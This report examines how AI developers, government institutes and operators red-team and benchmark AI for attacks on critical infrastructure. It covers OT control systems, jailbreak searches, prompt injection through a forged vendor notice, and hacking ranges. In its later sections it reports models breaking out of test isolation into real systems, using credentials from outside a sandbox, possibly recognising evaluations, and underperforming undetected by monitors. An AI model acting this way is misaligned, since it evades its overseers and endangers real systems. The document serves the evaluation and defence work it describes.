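# Red-teaming and benchmarking for AI risks to critical infrastructure

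## Critical infrastructure, its control systems and the tests in use

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power, water, transport and communications, whose disruption would seriously harm the public. Attackers can use AI models to plan and carry out intrusions into these systems. Operators can also install AI in the systems they run, where it may fail or someone may manipulate it. AI developers, government institutes and university groups test models for these dangers, and many of their results are scores, such as the fraction of hacking tasks a model solved.

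Whether a model that passes today's tests could help people harm a power grid or waterworks, and whether one that fails is safe, depends a good deal on how the plant works. The harm that matters happens at a pump or a circuit breaker, and a great many tests stop well short of either.

### From the office to the pump

A water utility uses information technology (IT) to handle data such as email, files and customer accounts, and operational technology (OT) to monitor and control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how the parts of an OT system usually fit together. A hypothetical mid-sized utility would have most of these parts.

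Many operators divide their networks into numbered levels, following the Purdue model. Levels 4 and 5 contain the utility's office systems. Below them, a buffer network with firewalls filters traffic between the offices and the plant. Level 3 contains systems that serve the whole site, such as a database of past readings. Level 2 runs the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which operators use to monitor and control the plant. Level 1 consists of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and drive pumps and valves. The sensors, pumps and valves themselves make up Level 0. NIST advises operators to let each level communicate only with adjacent levels, so that an office computer cannot address a PLC directly. Some sites also install a gateway that passes data in only one direction.

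For example, when the water in a storage tank drops, a sensor reports the level to the PLC, which compares it with a set point (the target value an engineer entered) and starts the pump. Loops like this run continuously, with cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes, and nobody watches each cycle. The control centre collects the PLC's readings at intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and displays them on the operator's screen. The operator can change the set point or stop the pump by hand. But an operator at the screen knows the state of the plant only from readings sent over the network, so an intruder who falsifies them can hide a change or trick the operator into taking a harmful action.

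Some devices act without human intervention. A protective relay on the pump's power supply monitors the current and disconnects the motor when it detects a fault, without instruction from the control centre. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites commonly add a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors and logic and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Engineers used to keep these systems physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a failure of one would leave the other working. Some newer designs let the two communicate.

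These layers give a rough measure of how many barriers an intruder must cross. Someone who steals an office worker's password has reached Level 4, which is still several barriers from the pump, and even if they reach the pump, the relay may cut in. Some routes bypass these barriers, because engineers and vendors often need remote access to distant sites. In 2000, a man whom an Australian local government had turned down for a job used a radio transmitter to break into the controls of its sewage system, without going through anyone's email. He did so as many as 46 times over two months, by NIST's account, and released about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage into rivers and parks.

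### Why operational technology is a different target

IT departments worry mainly about the confidentiality and integrity of data, while a plant's engineers put human safety first and the continuity of the process second. NIST calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Many ordinary IT practices are therefore unsuitable for a plant. Rebooting a machine to fix it may halt production. Operators can install security updates only after they and the vendors have tested them, and only during an outage, which often has to be scheduled days or weeks ahead. Control components also stay in use for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for an office computer, and many older devices lack the computing power for encryption or even password protection.

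Devices exchange messages in agreed formats called protocols. According to NIST, "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level." A controller that uses such a protocol cannot check whether a command came from the operator or an intruder.

The OT end of an attack seems only partly easy, because an attacker who can send a PLC a command must still know which command would do damage. In *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) accept that AI may help to carry attack techniques from IT into OT, but they hold that an effective attack still takes knowledge of the protocol, the physical process and the engineering of the particular site. AI models may also find OT harder to interpret than office IT. In *CritBench*, a benchmark for electrical substations, Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026) point out that office-style test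 environments tend to return self-explanatory errors, whereas models in their own trials struggled with the bare numerical codes of one industrial protocol.

The same fragility makes these systems dangerous to test. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes three cases in which testers did harm with routine methods. Two involved a ping sweep, which sends a message to every address on a network to see which devices answer. One sweep activated a nine-foot robotic arm, which swung through 180 degrees while a person was in the room but luckily out of reach. The other froze the controls of a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In the third case, a gas utility had hired consultants to test its office network. They strayed into a part connected to the SCADA system and locked that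 system up, which stopped the flow of gas for four hours.

Duggan recommended listening passively, reading configuration files and scanning a duplicate system instead of the live one. His cases are more than twenty years old, and much of that equipment has presumably been replaced, but NIST still tells operators never to use live operational systems for testing.

### The tests and what they run on

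So nobody can responsibly turn an AI attacker loose on a working waterworks to see what happens, and testers use stand-ins.

Red-teaming is the loosest kind of test, in which people or programs play the adversary and look for weaknesses. The term has two meanings, which causes some confusion. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, uses it for adversarial probing of an AI system, for example to find out which requests it refuses. Security staff at a utility would use it for a mock attack on their own network, in which AI might be one of the attacker's tools.

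A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that testers can compare AI systems. Hacking benchmarks often consist of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the designer builds a small system with a weakness and hides a string of text, the flag, where only a successful intruder could read it. Producing the string solves the task, which makes scoring automatic and hard to dispute. However, a flag proves only that someone got in, not what they could have done to a machine. For some of its 81 tasks, CritBench therefore uses a scoring program that checks, through a separate channel, whether a simulated circuit breaker has changed position.

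Larger tests use cyber ranges or testbeds. A cyber range is an isolated, simulated network where attackers and defenders can practise, and which the organisers can wipe and restore afterwards. A testbed is a laboratory installation with real industrial equipment or a detailed physical simulation of it, so a bad command has a real or simulated physical effect. NIST (2022), for instance, tested protective software for manufacturers in two laboratory settings, one representing an assembly line and the other continuous chemical production.

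The system being tested is usually an agent, an AI model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps. At each step in CritBench, the model reads its instructions and its memory of what has happened so far, then picks a tool. The tool acts on the simulated equipment, and the output goes into the model's memory. The run ends when the model submits an answer, runs out of time, or reaches its token budget, a cap on the amount of text it may process (a token is a word or a piece of one). The software that supplies the tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold.

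The scaffold can substantially affect a model's score. When Keppler and colleagues gave their models little beyond an ordinary command line, the models succeeded 58.1% of the time. With tools the team had built for substation protocols, they succeeded 77.8% of the time under otherwise equal conditions. A published score therefore applies only to the combination of model, scaffold and budget tested, and a real attacker could use a better scaffold and a bigger budget.

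### AI as the attacker's tool and AI as part of the plant

The discussion so far has covered AI used by attackers. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) consider both this malicious use and the weaknesses and failures of AI that operators have installed themselves. Before the June 2024 workshop, they surveyed reported uses and found no explicit example of generative AI (models that produce text, code or images) in OT, although operators were considering it and already used older kinds of machine learning there. Later guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber security agencies, places predictive models mostly on Levels 0 to 3, where they detect signs that a machine is failing, and language models mostly in the offices above those levels.

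An installed AI system gives attackers a new way in. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a grid operator uses an AI assistant to sort incidents and suggest actions. The assistant draws on manuals, tickets and vendors' notices. Without ever breaking into a controller, an adversary tampers with one of these sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Security researchers call this prompt injection if the tampering consists of instructions that the assistant obeys.

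Results from a test for one role are little guide to the other. A high score on a test of attack skills is a bad sign for public safety. It is somewhat reassuring when an installed assistant scores well at its job, but the score doesn't show whether a forged maintenance notice could mislead the assistant or what it could reach if misled.

### Three risks

The danger that gets most attention is that AI may speed up attacks by shortening the work of scouting a target, writing deceptive emails and adapting known attacks. It may also let less skilled people attempt all of this. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, so measuring it requires comparing the two. A benchmark on which an agent works alone measures what the agent can do, which is related to uplift but not the same. Thapa and colleagues, whose literature search ended in January 2026, judged the evidence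 strongest for AI that assists an attacker or works semi-autonomously, and weaker for AI that compromises infrastructure entirely by itself. Models have advanced since then, so that judgement may already be dated. The reviewers also think attackers can move faster than defenders at a utility, who have to wait for approvals and human checks.

The second risk is that an attack spreads from IT to OT. If attacks stayed in the office network, their speed there would matter much less. Few plants can cut the connection between the two, because managers want production figures and engineers want remote access. NIST notes that some control networks also rely on the office network for basic services, such as looking up addresses, so an attack on the office network can disable equipment that the intruder never touched. Failures can also pass from one utility to another. In an example from the same NIST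 guide, a fault in the radio links of a power company's SCADA system takes a large generator offline, the imbalance blacks out a region, and water treatment stops because it has no electricity. Little research covers the part AI might play in such chains. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues included in their review, 157 dealt with what AI enables attackers and defenders to do, and only 23 dealt with spread between systems.

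Loss of control authority is the third. Control authority is the effective power to decide what the equipment does, regardless of who formally holds it. Infrastructure already uses machines that act without human approval, such as the relay on the pump, and people are often too slow to do the same job. But a relay follows a rule that an engineer set in advance and can inspect, while a language model's output depends on the text it is given. CISA and ASD's ACSC observe that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. They advise against using such models for safety decisions in OT. Requiring human approval partly addresses this problem, provided the person has the time and information to refuse. In the scenario with the tired grid operator, a person approved an action that the adversary had chosen.

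### What a score can support

Validity is the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Three questions help to judge validity for any of these tests.

Keppler and colleagues found that existing benchmarks overwhelmingly test IT tasks, such as breaking into websites, reverse-engineering programs and gaining administrator rights on a Linux computer. A model could get full marks on these tasks without ever working with a PLC.

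A benchmark score can overstate or understate the ability it is meant to measure. In a note on cheating in AI evaluations, NIST warns that as models get better at solving problems, they may also find new ways to cheat, such as exploiting a loophole in a task's design. It advises testers to read the records of what the model did. A score can also be too low because the scaffold is poor or the budget small. An average score also doesn't show how reliable an agent is. An agent could score one in three by always completing the same third of the tasks or by completing every task a third of the time, and a plant's defenders would want to know which. Princeton University researchers submitted their findings on agent reliability to NIST in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance on automated benchmarks. When NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices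 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

For the questions about the grid, this makes a failed test weaker evidence than it looks, because the failure shows only that one model did not complete the task with a particular set of tools and a particular budget. If a model passes without cheating, the result shows that the task is possible under the test's conditions.

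A remaining question is whether a test predicts results outside the laboratory. Thapa and colleagues describe a mismatch between research and practice. AI security research often assumes offline evaluation, models open to inspection, a controlled environment and an adversary with known limits, while operators have plants that run continuously, AI products they cannot inspect, decades-old equipment and very little time to intervene. A simulated network without defenders or protective relays overstates what an attacker could do, while one with tidy, up-to-date software and a single permitted route may understate it. Because live plants are off limits, such predictions can be checked only against experiments on similar equipment and the record of actual attacks.

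## Red-teaming by AI developers and the rules for operators

AI developers can test a model before releasing it, and utilities can test an AI system before connecting it to a plant. Most public information about developers' tests comes from system cards, which companies publish with a new model to describe its abilities, its safeguards and how they tested both. Utilities rarely publish anything comparable, so the evidence about them comes mainly from official guidance, laws and occasional surveys.

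### From threat model to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described its tests in enough detail to follow the whole process. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model's cybersecurity capability can reach the High level or, above it, the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards.

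The process begins with a threat model, an account of who might do harm with the AI and how. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three catastrophic cybersecurity scenarios: disruption of industrial control systems, OT or other critical infrastructure; an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software; and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra provides uplift, meaning that it reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. OpenAI also considers the case where there is no malicious user and the model breaks into something on its own initiative.

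Next, the developer decides what testers can see and which safeguards to turn off. Testers run the model without the safeguards that ship with the product to learn what it can do, because a refusal might hide an ability that a determined attacker could unlock later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes testing without these safeguards as standard practice. To check whether the safeguards work, testers leave them on and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse.

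Running a capable model with its safeguards off is itself risky, much like the ping sweeps that Duggan described. Anthropic found four cases in which its models gained access to real organisations' systems because a partner's misconfigured test had connected the models to the open internet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

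Benchmarks and human experts then measure what the model can do. In the most demanding trials of Astra, OpenAI's security staff gave the model a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. This makes the result easier to interpret than those of most AI-assisted security research, where a human expert often guides the model.

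Testing the safeguards is a separate job, and much of it is automated. OpenAI replayed known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them, and ran searches for new ones. The known jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits (programs or techniques that use a flaw to break into a system) on its benchmark. But the searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. One part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics processor time.

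Four private red-teaming firms also attacked the safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer of protection had blocked a request. OpenAI wanted jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden help without making the model much worse at the task, and none of the firms found one that met its criteria. Given what the company's own searches had turned up, this result is probably as much a sign of how hard the search was as evidence that no such jailbreaks exist. OpenAI expects some to exist for any model of this kind.

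The last step is the decision to release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a confidential report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. The company that gains from a launch therefore also decides whether the evidence is strong enough to go ahead.

The decision also covers who gets which version. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that attackers could use a flaw. With the access that vetted security professionals can get through a programme called Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. A criminal who took over a vetted professional's account would therefore get much more help than the public version gives. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model.

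### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making Astra the first model to receive it.

A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. (A hardened system is one whose owners have deliberately closed off the easy ways in.) The second is to invent a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from beginning to end, given only a broad goal. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, it explained that the model stayed at High because it could find flaws and pieces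 of exploits but could not complete such an attack by itself.

The best evidence for the higher rating comes from the supervised trials. In one, OpenAI had Astra try to break into a widely used browser, with up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts noticed that its copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial on a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

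The benchmark scores are harder to interpret. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine (the part that runs programs embedded in web pages). OpenAI suspects that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

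*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models' hacking ability. Irregular worked with OpenAI but used its own tasks. Astra succeeded in 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 34. On ten longer scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Irregular concluded that malicious use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

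That last finding is slightly at odds with the Critical rating. The results may be compatible, since OpenAI's trials ran for many hours with dozens of helpers, and a larger budget often produces more successes. Still, OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, while its published trials cover one browser and one operating system. The rating seems to be a cautious reading of strong evidence, and erring toward caution is probably right because the rating triggers extra safeguards.

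OpenAI has since applied the 'Critical' rating again, to a specialised hacking model it released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, so the definition of 'Critical' may change.

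### Whether the thresholds and tests cover infrastructure

OpenAI's threat model includes OT, but none of the cyber tests in Astra's system card covers it. The model did not have to operate a PLC, interpret a substation's protocol or predict what a command would do to a pump. The closest task is to work out how compiled programs, including some firmware (the software built into devices), function without seeing their source code. Astra solved 99.2% of these problems within four attempts. This skill is useful for studying an unfamiliar controller, but it doesn't provide the knowledge of the physical process that, according to Thapa and colleagues, an effective attack still needs.

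The card doesn't describe any test with live defenders either. The closest are Irregular's evasion tasks, in which Astra succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for its predecessor. So evasion, the skill an intruder would need on a closely watched network, improved least. Many utilities may not watch their networks that closely.

Another difficulty with the emphasis on hardened targets is that a model well short of Critical might be good enough to help attack a plant that isn't hardened, such as one with 15-year-old controllers and protocols that don't check who is sending a command. OpenAI's High level fits this case better. OpenAI explained in an earlier post that this level includes models that meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites, aimed at real-world effects. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, which may have been the more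 important warning for a small waterworks. It gives the same rating to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models in the same family as Astra.

Anthropic organises its results differently. It released one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1, with strict safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users. In the summary of their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic assesses chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment under its Responsible Scaling Policy (its counterpart to OpenAI's framework). It reports the cyber tests separately and doesn't assign the model a cyber level.

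| | Infrastructure in a cyber threshold | Tests on OT | Tests with defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | High covers industrial intrusions; Critical covers "critical systems" but names no sector | None among the cyber tests in the system card | No live defenders described; some evasion tasks |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | No cyber level in the card's summary | The summary names only tests on ordinary software | The summary mentions none |

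The companies' verdicts are therefore hard to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. It also reports that Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. The difference between this assessment and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra might lie mostly in how each company defines and labels the danger, though a utility manager reading both could reasonably conclude that Claude is much less dangerous.

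Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. Unless Anthropic excluded flaws that could have appeared in the model's training data, this score may partly reflect memorization, the same problem that OpenAI noticed on ExploitBench.

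### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

The main argument for red-teaming is that it adapts to the system under test. OpenAI needed an open-ended search to find new jailbreaks for Astra, which would have looked safe if the company had only replayed old ones. Fixed benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired two of its older cyber tests because its models were scoring near the top, so the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. An expert can also notice that the browser is missing a protection and ask for another attempt, while a scoring program would have recorded a success.

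In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue that red-teaming has narrowed from a way of questioning a whole plan or organisation to a search for flaws in individual models, so it misses problems that arise when models, users and their surroundings interact. OpenAI's tests partly address this objection because they cover the model together with its filters and monitors. But they cover only OpenAI's own product, so they may miss problems that arise when a utility uses it.

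Developers' prompt injection tests can't establish whether an attack would harm a utility; that requires testing the utility's own system. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attack in 480 still succeeded, which matters if an adversary can plant text in thousands of documents. And in Thapa and colleagues' scenario of the tired grid operator, the forged vendor notice might contain no instructions, only a false statement about a piece of equipment. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still treat that statement as true.

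*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha et al., 2025) argues that AI red teams should learn from the teams that have long run mock attacks on computer networks. Those teams imitate realistic adversaries, agree on formal rules of engagement, and have tools for repeating an exercise. By this standard, OpenAI's threat model is better than its testing, at least for infrastructure. OpenAI lists the disruption of OT as a catastrophe to prevent, but its evidence about what Astra could contribute comes from browsers, operating systems, phones and databases.

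Repeating the tests is also difficult for outsiders. OpenAI reasonably withholds the names of the products Astra broke into and the details of the attacks, because some users may not have installed the patches yet. It also warns that scores generally should not be compared across system cards, because its tests and grading methods keep changing. For example, it changed how it scores ExploitBench between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which raised results slightly.

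The final judgement is even harder to reproduce. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. He agrees with most of the resulting decisions, including the one on biological weapons, but wants Anthropic to state in advance what result would change its mind. That seems a fair request of any developer. If OpenAI had specified in advance how many hardened systems count as "many", readers could check the Critical rating themselves.

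Models may recognise when they are being tested, a newer problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the reasons why testing before release has become harder. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running a program safely), where most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. According to Help Net Security, the model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 also said they might be under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. The drop could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

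OpenAI has a related worry about Astra. When staff instructed the model to underperform in evaluations, it could do so undetected by the company's monitors. OpenAI has seen this kind of evasion mostly when its staff asked for it, and it found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. Even so, a low score is less reassuring if the model can fake one.

### What governments ask operators to test

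The most detailed official advice for utilities that buy AI systems, for example to predict when a generator will fail, comes from CISA and ASD's ACSC. They wrote it with security agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies first ask whether the operator needs AI or whether an established tool would do.

If it does, the agencies recommend a series of increasingly realistic tests. An operator starts on equipment set aside for testing, where crude simulations are acceptable because they let engineers try many versions quickly. Virtual controllers are fine as long as physical effects don't matter. As the system matures, the operator moves to a more realistic copy of the plant, including hardware in the loop, which means connecting real devices to a simulated process. The AI should go into the working plant only after sufficient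 testing on this copy, and testing should continue once it is there. The agencies don't define "sufficient" or set a pass mark.

They want operators to know how often the system raises false alarms and how that compares with the number of real faults. Suppose an AI monitors 1,000 pumps, of which five are about to fail, and it catches all five but wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones. A vendor could advertise this system as 98% accurate, but operators would get about 20 false alarms along with the five real ones and might well start ignoring them all.

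The guidance also mentions red-teaming briefly. In an example about predictive maintenance, the agencies list regular offensive security assessments or AI red-teaming among the ways to monitor the system. They also advise operators to update their threat models with attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the data that a model learns from. They don't say what an AI red team at a power station should try, how often it should test, or what access it should have, so an operator could satisfy the wording with a superficial test.

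The agencies' advice on human control depends on what the AI can do. If a system only makes recommendations, operators can put them through the approval process they already use for changes to the plant. The agencies advise limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem may escalate before anyone notices it. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they want fixed triggers that bring in a person, such as a safety limit, a change in the plant's state or a reading from an independent sensor.

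The agencies also ask for a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual operation, and for thresholds that determine when this happens. Staff have to keep practising manual skills so that they can take over. To limit what a manipulated AI could reach, the agencies recommend that plants push data out to the AI, so that it never needs a standing connection into the control network.

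This advice is sensible but entirely voluntary. The agencies also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for IT, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards that plants require. A utility that wants to follow the advice will have to design many of its own tests.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Broadly, a safety component is a part that protects people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to manage and test for risks, protect the systems against manipulation, and design them so that a person can oversee and stop them.

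The Act's preamble lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components, but excludes components used only for cybersecurity. An AI tool that sorts security alerts for a grid operator might therefore not count as a safety component, even though an attacker who tampered with it could hide an intrusion.

### How many operators red-team their AI

There is little evidence on how many operators do any of this. Perfettibile writes in *If AI is compromised, what fails next in critical energy operations?* that 9% of energy organisations conduct AI red-teaming exercises, a figure he takes from the *Data Security and Compliance Risk: 2026 Forecast Report*. He also reports that 14% have a plan for responding to incidents that involve AI, 13 percentage points below the average across industries, and that fewer than a third of energy companies' boards give AI governance dedicated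 attention.

Perfettibile is a general manager at Kiteworks, which sells data security products and so benefits when customers feel unprepared. The 9% figure could still be right, but his article doesn't give the sample size, list the countries or explain how respondents were chosen. If only 33 energy organisations had answered, 9% would be three of them.

The question may also have confused respondents. Some might have counted an ordinary mock attack on the company's network, or left out a vendor's tests of an AI product the company uses. The figure also doesn't distinguish a chatbot in the billing department from a model that adjusts voltage, or companies that run AI in their plants from those that don't. Crichton and colleagues' 2024 survey suggests that some of the 91% may have had no generative AI in the plant to red-team.

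Perfettibile compares energy with other industries on several measures, but not on red-teaming, so his article doesn't show that the sector lags behind there. The sector does well on other measures. For example, half of energy organisations control access to their AI datasets, compared with 35% across industries. A low rate of red-teaming is plausible, because the practice is new and there is little official advice on doing it in a plant. But the 9% figure is too poorly documented to use as a baseline.

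## General hacking benchmarks and simulated office networks

Because utilities publish little, most claims about AI attacks on infrastructure rest on controlled tests of ordinary IT hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has published a long series of these tests. The first ones used small, isolated tasks, and AISI now also has models attack simulated company networks.

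### From flags to a time horizon

A raw score on capture-the-flag tasks, such as 60%, is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks were easy. AISI therefore converts its scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. The length of a task is the time a human expert would need to complete it.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of task at which a model would succeed 80% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its "narrow cyber suite" and used expert estimates for the rest. Each model then attempts the tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI calculates the 80% estimate from its successes and failures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. This figure applies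 only to tasks like those in the suite, and it is rough even there, since models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily finish some that people find hard.

AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing a bit less than threefold per year. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. This estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

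AISI may not be able to measure the time horizons of the newest models with this suite. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap. To locate a model's horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and AISI has almost none left. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons for these models. The cap keeps the trend measurable by limiting what the models can do. This is reasonable for comparing models, but the capped results are a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

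### The Last Ones

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether a model can use many skills in sequence. It imitates a company network with about 20 computers on four subnetworks, and the attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With only ten runs each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. But the later version of Mythos Preview also finished a second range that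 no model had completed before, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

The range is easier to attack than a real company network because the attack starts with access already gained, the network contains known weaknesses arranged in a chain, and there are no active defenders or defensive tools. The model also isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company, so it can try one noisy approach after another, while a human intruder might have to get in quietly on the first attempt.

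AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. This limit is less reassuring for infrastructure than for a bank, because a small water utility might well have such a network.

### A network with no planted route

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The corporate, management and research departments had separate systems for user accounts, and endpoint protection (software that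 detects and blocks malicious programs on a computer) ran automatically.

AISI told the models to obtain the research administrator's password in scrambled form and gave them no other guidance. In results published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

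This largely answers the objection that models only follow paths set up by the test's designers. It doesn't show whether they could get past a security team, because no people or AI on the range responded to the attack. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days, which would give a watchful team a fair amount of time to notice.

The models also had some unintended help. A misconfigured router let them reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. Unlike most organisations' networks, the simulated one was also small and had no cloud services. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans a version with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should allow it to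 test breaking in separately from moving around inside.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

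### Other simulated intrusions

The longer scenarios that Irregular used to test Astra come from a benchmark that tries to include the people missing from AISI's ranges. *CyScenarioBench* describes how Irregular studies a real incident, arranges the attacker's decisions in an attack tree (a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step), and builds a new network around the tree. Some scenarios include simulated employees, some easier to deceive than others, and monitoring tools that react to the intruder.

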